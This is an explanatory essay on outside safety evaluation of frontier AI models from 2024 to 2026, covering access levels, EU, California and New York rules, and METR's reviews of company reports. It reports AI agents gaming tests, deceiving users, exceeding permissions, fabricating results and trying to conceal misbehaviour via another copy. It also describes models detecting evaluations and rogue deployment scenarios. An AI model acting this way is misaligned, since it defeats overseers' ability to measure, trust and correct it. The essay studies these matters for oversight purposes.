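METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks, and AISI had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Companies could call both outside testing because nobody had settled how much access an evaluator needs for its findings to be trusted. From 2024, researchers tried to define adequate access, while lawmakers in Europe, California and New York had to decide whether to require outside evaluation at all.

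### Why prompts and answers are not enough

In 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, and his colleagues argued that black-box access can't support a rigorous audit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues including Casper (2026), gives a fuller account of what evaluators need. The argument starts from the practically endless number of prompts a model can receive. An evaluator can try only a few, so the result depends heavily on which ones. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as an odd phrase that makes it misbehave. An evaluator who doesn't type the phrase won't see the misbehaviour.

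*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that current methods mostly amount to asking a model whether it is safe. This is a little unfair, since evaluators such as METR give models difficult tasks and observe what they do. If a model completes a dangerous task, black-box access is enough to prove that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, be hiding it, or have needed a better prompt.

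White-box access helps evaluators tell these explanations apart. They can look for internal activity associated with lying. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the model's output, to search for inputs that make it misbehave. But most of the evidence that this works comes from open models, which anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefits for closed models, which matter most, are plausible but untested.

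### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues describe access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, safety filters on or off | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, and log-probabilities (how likely the model was to choose each piece of text) | Full view of the model's internal activity and the ability to change it |
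| Information | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, simple statements about the company's own test results | Detailed methods behind those results, and settings for the model's tools | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, the exact thresholds of safety filters |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
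| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Even larger jumps, or a release that depends on the result |

Level 1 is more demanding than it sounds. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, which is only 15 working days, and most evaluators in 2025 had less. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 working days.

They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach", since companies had between them already provided most of what it requires. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and their known weaknesses. But no company appeared to have told outsiders more about its training data than Level 1 requires.

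A company can offer different levels of each kind of access, but more of one rarely makes up for less of another. An evaluator who has complete records of the training data but can only type prompts would still struggle to find a backdoor. Hundreds of pages of internal results don't help an evaluator much if they arrive with a week left.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that its new model can't give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.

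At Level 1, an evaluator gives laboratory problems to a helpful-only version of the model and reads its reasoning. The company also states that its own tests found nothing worse. If the model does badly, readers can believe that a month of skilled prompting failed to bring out the ability, but the model may still have it. For example, if the model has a 1% chance of answering a crucial question correctly on each try, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the correct answer, and a patient criminal might ask more often.

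At Level 2, the evaluator can read that 1% from the log-probabilities, at least when the answer is short. It can also retrain the model on biology data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the retrained model still fails, readers can be fairly confident that an attacker with similar skill and resources would fail too.

At Level 3, the evaluator can examine the model's internal activity for signs that it can produce the answer but is withholding it. The evaluator can also check how the company filtered dangerous material out of the training data. With this access, there are far fewer explanations for a failure to answer besides a lack of ability, though methods for reading a model's internal activity are still imperfect.

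Even then, the company may have supplied a weaker model than the one it released. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, also January 2026) proposed four assurance levels that grade how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions, including the parts that depend on the company's honesty.

- At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for one system. Readers of the biology claim would have to trust the company that the tested model matched the released one.
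- At the second level, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and consider risks across the company. They might compare the company's summary of its biology tests with the original records, interview the staff who ran them, and ask whether employees were using a more capable version. Readers could then rely less on the company's word.
- At the third level, auditors would take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and procedures.
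- At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, such as a switched model or a hidden test result.

Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it for all frontier models. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, and consider the top two not yet feasible. They want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, a finding about biology might expire when the company retrains the model or connects it to new tools.

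The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would get more work and better access if companies took this advice. The recommendations therefore deserve scrutiny, but the basic point is hard to dispute, since METR had to assume in 2025 that OpenAI's checklist answers were true.

### Theft, secrets, cost and delay

Companies worry most about losing the model itself, because anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy. Charnock and colleagues accept that white-box access could let an evaluator reconstruct parts of a model, and in some cases perhaps the weights. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

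The usual technical solution is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. An evaluator sends its analysis there through a controlled connection and receives only the results. Evaluators could also work on the company's premises, which Tlaie and Farrell prefer in principle but consider unfeasible for now. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let both sides run a joint analysis without seeing each other's files. But all parties still have to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools need to become more efficient before they can handle large models reliably.

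A leak of the evaluator's findings could also help attackers get around the safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, and background checks.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator who works for several developers may pass on know-how without meaning to. Companies can let evaluators read sensitive documents only in a supervised room, or divide the work so that no single evaluator sees everything. They can also rely on non-disclosure agreements, but a broad agreement may protect the company from criticism as well as from competitors. A better agreement would list the secrets the evaluator must keep and let it publish the rest.

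Deeper access also takes up engineers' time when they may be busy with the launch. Common standards would reduce some of the negotiation. One candidate is AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. A company can also appoint one person to deal with the evaluators.

The problem of delay has no complete solution. Over twenty working days, or four weeks, the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluator could end up with thorough results for a version nobody will use. Log-probabilities can shorten some tests by reducing the number of samples an evaluator needs, but they don't help much with inventing a new test for unexpected behaviour.

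Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits may outweigh all these drawbacks, since companies already accept outside assessments that no law requires. This is one of their weaker arguments, because companies have mostly volunteered for much shallower assessments, and that is little evidence that they would find deeper ones worth the trouble.

### The EU Code: a duty to be evaluated

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Developers that don't sign the Code must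 comply with the Act in some other way.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a signatory to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, as part of the full assessment it completes before putting the model on the EU market. The signatory must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. The Code mentions chains of thought, helpful-only versions and even gradients, but only "as appropriate". A company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, a protection that AISI had asked for in 2024.

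The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, though Charnock and colleagues treat 20 working days as a minimum under the Code. A company that gave less time would probably have to explain why, but it would not automatically break its promise.

There are two exemptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The company must foresee no materially different way for that harm to occur, find that the new model scores no higher on relevant quick tests, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. It may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
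- The company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exemption makes sense for small updates. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gave the example of a company training three sizes of Claude at once. If the company could show that the largest was safe and protected the others in similar ways, it could use the exemption for the smaller ones. But the company makes the comparison itself, and the reference model can be one it released before the Code existed, as long as the company has no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

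The second exemption matters because a company that searches honestly may find no qualified evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. If a company finds none, the Code lets it launch without outside evaluation, provided it still judges the risk acceptable.

An evaluator must be independent of the company in its finances, operations and management, and free to reach its own conclusions. But the company still chooses the evaluator, just as the polluting factories in Gujarat chose their auditors under the system that produced many false reports.

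The Code gives evaluators more freedom once a model is on sale. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. The clauses on evaluation before release don't limit such delays, so evaluators may be freer to publish what they find after launch.

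### How voluntary practice entered the Code

An early draft of the Code, from late 2024, already promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the EU's AI Office or suitable third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The final text is far more specific about access and time, but it contains the two exemptions.

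It also ties the law to what companies already do. Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and best practice is what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the Code probably requires signatories to give evaluators black-box access before release, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon already did.

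This is one of the clearest ways for an invitation to become a precedent. If several leading developers let evaluators retrain their models, a company that refused would find it harder to call its own arrangements appropriate. It also gives developers a reason to grant less access, since granting more could raise the standard they must all meet later.

The Code's influence may extend beyond its signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's evaluation clauses with the practices of eight developers, including China's DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

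The Act's duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission could enforce them a year later. Enforcement will depend partly on staffing. The experts who led drafting of the Safety and Security chapter expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules, but urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### California: a duty to disclose

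California's legislature first tried to require audits in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have made developers assess their models' risks before release, subject to third-party auditing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the group's argument that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent has to check companies' claims. The group gave the example of the tobacco industry, which had misled the public despite the evidence available.

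The next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on transparency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill's 8 July version. That version would have required developers to publish the results of any assessment by an outside evaluator they had hired, and to disclose how much time and access the evaluator had before release, whether it was independent, and any limits on what it could test or tell the public. The committee proposed adding yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

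SB 53 still contained the audit section when Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) appeared on 26 August. The legislature amended the bill on 5 September, and the summary of that version in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting but no audits. Newsom signed the bill without the audit section on 29 September. His earlier veto may have made legislators cautious about sending him another bill with an audit duty.

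California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its two rules on outside evaluation apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each developer's published safety framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

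A company can comply with both by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, agreeing to explain how outsiders took part, if any did. California required the largest developers to make this disclosure but left the evaluation itself optional. Legislators also dropped the most useful details of the July version, which would have required OpenAI to disclose its right to block some of METR's conclusions. The final law lets OpenAI mention METR's involvement without describing those terms.

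Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that without outside verification the state might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, since officials will depend mainly on companies' own reports and on whistleblowers.

Besides its two disclosure rules on outside evaluation, the law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and bars it from making materially misleading claims about doing so. If the developer promises in that framework that outsiders will test its most capable models, the promise is enforceable while it remains there. The developer can remove the promise, but must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

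The legislature also specified that giving an evaluator a model doesn't count as deploying it, so testing can begin before the company publishes its transparency report.

SB 53 contains direct evidence that lawmakers built on voluntary practice. In its findings, legislators credited the major developers with making the publication of safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but noted that their reporting was inconsistent. A developer can also meet the reporting duty with an ordinary system card. But legislators did not treat outside evaluation as equally established. The proposed 2030 start date for audits suggests that this was partly because few organisations were ready to do them.

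### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

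Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included third-party audits, but the final law omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Much of the text, including the definition of covered models, now comes from California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* describes. New York kept some rules of its own, such as a requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

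New York Law Journal (2025) reported that aggressive lobbying by technology companies and others led Hochul to soften the bill. It is less clear whether the lobbying is why the audits were removed. The state's financial regulator received broad power to write detailed rules, so the law's requirements may still grow.

| | Must outsiders evaluate the model? | Must the company disclose their role? | Status in mid-2026 |
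|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exemptions | Yes, in its report to the AI Office | Published in July 2025; a voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, publicly | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Framework and transparency duties modelled on California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### OpenAI and Anthropic propose their own rules

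While these laws were coming into force, the two companies that most often invited outside evaluators published their own ideas about what the standards should be, each addressing a different part of the problem.

The playbook OpenAI published in May 2026 covers how to run a test and report the result. Evaluators should state whether they are measuring what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. They should also describe the tools and computing budget the model had, and check for distortions such as cheating, refusals, faulty tasks and answers the model had already seen in training.

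Two of OpenAI's examples show how much this can matter. METR first measured a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR discounted successes that came from cheating. In one of AISI's hacking tests, letting a model process and produce ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested. A report that left out the amount of text allowed could easily present a low score as the limit of what the model can do.

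This is good advice, and a regulator could adopt much of it. But OpenAI did not address who should choose or pay the evaluator, how long the tests should last, or who should approve the report. It also deferred the question of how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, which is central to the work of Apollo and METR. A standard based only on the playbook would produce clearer reports but would not make evaluators more independent.

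In June, Anthropic (2026) directly addressed evaluators' independence in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal mainly for the US federal government. The proposal would require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law passing. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and could expect reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would then publish its own review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions or redactions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the report and the company's conduct during the review without permission.

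METR had worked in much the same way when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, so Anthropic was proposing to turn something close to its own voluntary arrangement into law. Supporters hoped a precedent would work this way. Complying would also be cheaper for Anthropic than for rivals that had never tried such a review.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarised the proposal as requiring an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. Anthropic's wording is narrower. It rules out a "financial interest in the developer" and major conflicts of interest among the people doing the review. A shareholder would fail that test, but an evaluator who charges the developer a fee might pass. Anthropic suggests government or pooled industry funding to keep evaluators independent, but does not require either.

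Anthropic also wanted to stop "evaluator shopping", where a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment was one of the reforms that together made Gujarat's pollution audits far more honest. But Anthropic wrote only that agencies "could" do this, and a law without random assignment would let developers keep choosing their own evaluators.

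The proposal doesn't clearly require outside testing before each launch either. The evaluator would review the latest risk report, which the developer would publish at least every six months, so a company might release a new model between reviews. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay published alongside the framework, comparing AI models to aircraft that must pass inspection before they enter service. The framework offers lawmakers an option that comes closer to this, in which an agency could seek to stop a developer from releasing further models if the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.

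Anthropic had backed the EU Code and the California and New York laws, but now considered transparency alone insufficient. The US government was not ready to go as far. An executive order that June led to an officially voluntary federal framework for testing models before release. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, supporters and opponents of AI regulation were united against the framework.

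## From testing a model to reviewing a company, January to July 2026

A powerful AI model can harm the public while only its developer has it, as METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves could steal the model's files, or an employee could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals nobody gave it while staff were using it, for example by sabotaging their research. Pre-release testing, like crash-testing cars, is timed as if the danger begins when the public uses the product, so a test in the last weeks before launch comes too late for these risks.

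Theft is also hard to undo, and a model's files can be stolen for as long as they exist, even after the company takes the model off the market or tells staff to stop using it. METR still thought pre-release testing was probably necessary, since it can prevent harm by malicious customers. METR also wanted companies to test models before staff used them widely, forecast what the next model would be able to do, and protect whistleblowers better.

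Apollo Research likewise expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them, because a company can use them to speed up its own research out of sight of rivals and regulators. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) extends the argument to training. An evaluator who sees only the final version of a scheming model will miss the scheming if the model misbehaves only when it can get away with it and nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might have hidden the scheming less well.

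### Four companies open their internal models

In early 2026, METR carried out its planned assessment of whole companies with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The process had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
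2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote one public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

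METR judged the agents' means, or capabilities, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

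The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. The most advanced models also still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read it. METR based this second finding partly on what the companies told it about the models' internal design, and on their statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. Anthropic's mistaken answer about its own training in 2025 shows that even a cooperative company can get such a statement wrong.

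METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

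METR considers periodic reviews of this kind a much more promising way to assess misalignment than testing one model at its launch. They can cover models that are never released to the public, and they don't have to finish before a launch date. Google and Meta, which had disclosed little about outside testing, also took part.

### What the companies could keep out

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on METR's earlier contracts. But the companies could still influence it in other ways, and METR was unusually frank about them.

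Any company could withdraw without public notice any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

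The report doesn't compare companies, so a customer can't learn from it whether Google monitors its agents better than Meta does. Neither company therefore gains customers by monitoring better, which removes much of the reward for being careful.

Silent exit undermines the theory of unravelling more directly, because outsiders can no longer tell who is withholding something. Amazon, for example, does not appear in METR's report. METR may not have asked Amazon, or Amazon may have declined. Under the rules, a company could also have joined, read an alarming private report and left. Nothing suggests that any company did this, but readers can't rule it out, so they can't fairly hold a company's absence against it.

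The option could also distort the public's picture of the industry. If six companies joined, METR found serious trouble at two of them, and those two left, the public would read a reassuring report about the other four.

METR offered silent exit because it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and because nobody had run such a process before. A company that joined could not know what METR would find, so a private way out made joining less risky. In return, METR got more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in any earlier evaluation of this kind.

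That was a reasonable trade for a first attempt, but it will be harder to justify in later rounds, when companies know what they are agreeing to. METR itself wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

METR had also continued the kind of review it first tried on Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025. On 11 February 2026, six days after the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage report on that model. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, which allowed METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions in March and recommended that readers use its review of the original.

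In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the redactions by four criteria, which it had also used in 2025:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the company's public reason for removing it.
- **Balance:** whether the redaction weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
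- **Materiality:** whether the missing text affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

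Other evaluators could easily adopt these criteria, but they apply only to text that a company writes and then removes. Anthropic told METR things in private that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether each one belonged there. A company could therefore be rated well on its redactions by leaving awkward facts out of the first draft.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible, but it was less convinced by some of the evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model's abilities were limited, and reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with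 them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended proper tests instead.

Anthropic also told METR privately about methodological problems in one of its own experiments, which measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

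METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators cannot have this evidence before a launch.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic report, in which the company argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The review was a useful test of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which was revised in February and requires a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases (Anthropic, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had promised to make good arguments and would itself "decide what is a good argument". METR's review could not force Anthropic to act, but it let readers see that an informed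 outsider found the argument inadequate.

Anthropic still selects its reviewers. According to the company, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the company's directors, has had the power since April to request a review and approve the selection. Management therefore no longer makes the choice alone, but this is a weaker safeguard than the random assignment Gujarat introduced for its pollution auditors.

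### OpenAI returns to the old terms

In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The Frontier Risk Report had made this easier, because OpenAI could update its answers to a questionnaire METR had written for that project. But the project's better publication terms did not apply to this evaluation.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR examined | The company's control over publication |
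|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 review, March | Anthropic's argument about sabotage | Anthropic could veto the review, but METR could say publicly that it was under way |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and practices at four companies | No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own information or leave silently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | One model before its release | OpenAI had to approve the text and could block conclusions that relied on non-public information |

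Anthropic's veto may be less severe than it looks, because the public knew about the review and would probably have noticed if it never appeared. A company's silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report would have been much harder to notice. OpenAI accepted freer terms for a review of four companies than it did a month later for a test of its own new model. So a company can accept better terms for one kind of review without treating them as the minimum for later ones.

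### When the model games the test

METR learned a good deal from OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that METR's estimates of its time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with answers it found by exploiting a bug. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

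METR nevertheless took some reassurance from the misbehaviour, because OpenAI had monitored its internal use closely, had avoided training the model's reasoning to look innocent, and had told METR about the incidents it found. METR reasoned that if these practices revealed the model's relatively obvious faults, OpenAI would probably also catch worse ones, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

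OpenAI estimated how the model would behave in real use by giving it tasks that OpenAI employees had given an earlier model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that in about one coding task in 400, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples included inventing research results and uploading sensitive data to services the user had not approved.

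Cheating mainly distorts measurements of what a model can do, while recognising a test distorts measurements of how it tends to behave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, an evaluator will measure a 2.5% rate of misbehaviour. If it comes to suspect a test 98% of the time, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The model then looks 25 times safer, although it behaves as before in real use.

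The evidence suggests that models have been getting better at recognizing when they are being tested, or at least mentioning it more. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, compared early and late checkpoints from one large training run. The rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. According to OpenAI, Apollo found such awareness in 22.1% of its samples for GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. Apollo reports in *A Science of Scheming* that the highest rate it had seen was in Meta's Muse Spark.

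Mentions of being tested were far less common in GPT-5.6 Sol's output than in GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing this down. Either would produce the same drop, so evaluators can't simply use what a model writes to correct their results.

Neither longer access nor government expertise will solve this, because a model can recognise a government's test too. Apollo Research warns that test awareness could also undermine the assessments that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 rely on. Meanwhile, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators were struggling with the pace of new models and the soaring cost of computing power.

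Evaluators can reduce the problem by relying less on staged tests. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave such tests little weight when judging whether agents would attempt harmful actions, and instead drew on incidents from the companies' real work. A model has less reason to suspect a test when it is doing an ordinary job for an employee. But the evaluator then depends on the company to notice incidents and report them honestly.

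Apollo's training-run assessments would look for evidence in the model's history. It proposes three kinds, which could start separately:

- **Checkpoint tests:** the evaluator tests versions saved during training and looks for a bad tendency that appears and then vanishes. The company can run these tests itself, or let the evaluator use the checkpoints directly, which would allow follow-up questions.
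- **Data inspections:** the evaluator examines the training material and what the model did with it. This could show whether training actually rewarded scheming, and whether one faulty dataset or a pressure across hundreds of tasks was responsible.
- **Process reviews:** the company records what went wrong during training and how it responded. If staff repeatedly see alarming reasoning and add examples of nicer reasoning, they may end up teaching the model to hide its thoughts, even if each correction was sensible.

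These assessments can run alongside training, so they don't have to delay a launch. Access is a harder problem, because companies won't share their most valuable secrets with evaluators who have no proven method, and evaluators can't develop a method without seeing real training runs. Apollo suggests starting with old runs, or with the data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became normal.

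Apollo cites pre-release testing as an encouraging example, saying it has "largely become standard practice" after looking very uncertain two years earlier. Its own list of contributions to system cards shows a slower spread. The list starts with OpenAI in August 2024, adds Anthropic in May 2025 and Meta in May 2026, and includes nothing for Google.

### Who decided that GPT-5.5 was safe enough

Even after a thorough test, someone still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Before launching GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI shared it with the British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI. Each received a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another that refused fewer requests. In AISI's tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.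 CAISI found better hacking skills than in earlier GPT models, but no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security.

These results made the safeguards more important, because OpenAI was about to offer the model to everyone. AISI had broken the original safeguards but could not check the repairs, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient anyway, and the company released the model without AISI's confirmation.

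The repairs may well have worked, and OpenAI could also ban users who raised suspicion. Configuration problems can usually be fixed, but nothing obliged OpenAI to delay the launch until AISI could try again. Anthropic, by contrast, had kept Mythos from the general public. Transformer judged Mythos to be about as capable of cyberattacks as OpenAI's model, or slightly more so. Government testers could inform both decisions, but each company set its own limit for acceptable risk. Transformer argued that neither company should have that power.

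Two months later, the US government came closer to taking it. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The government individually approved the first users, about 20 partners, according to The Next Web (2026).

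CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, but a White House official denied it. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the official said that the tests were voluntary and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI had noted that the standards called for in the president's June order were not yet final, so the next developer had no published standard to aim for.

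## Agent incidents and the dispute over sharing information, July to October 2026

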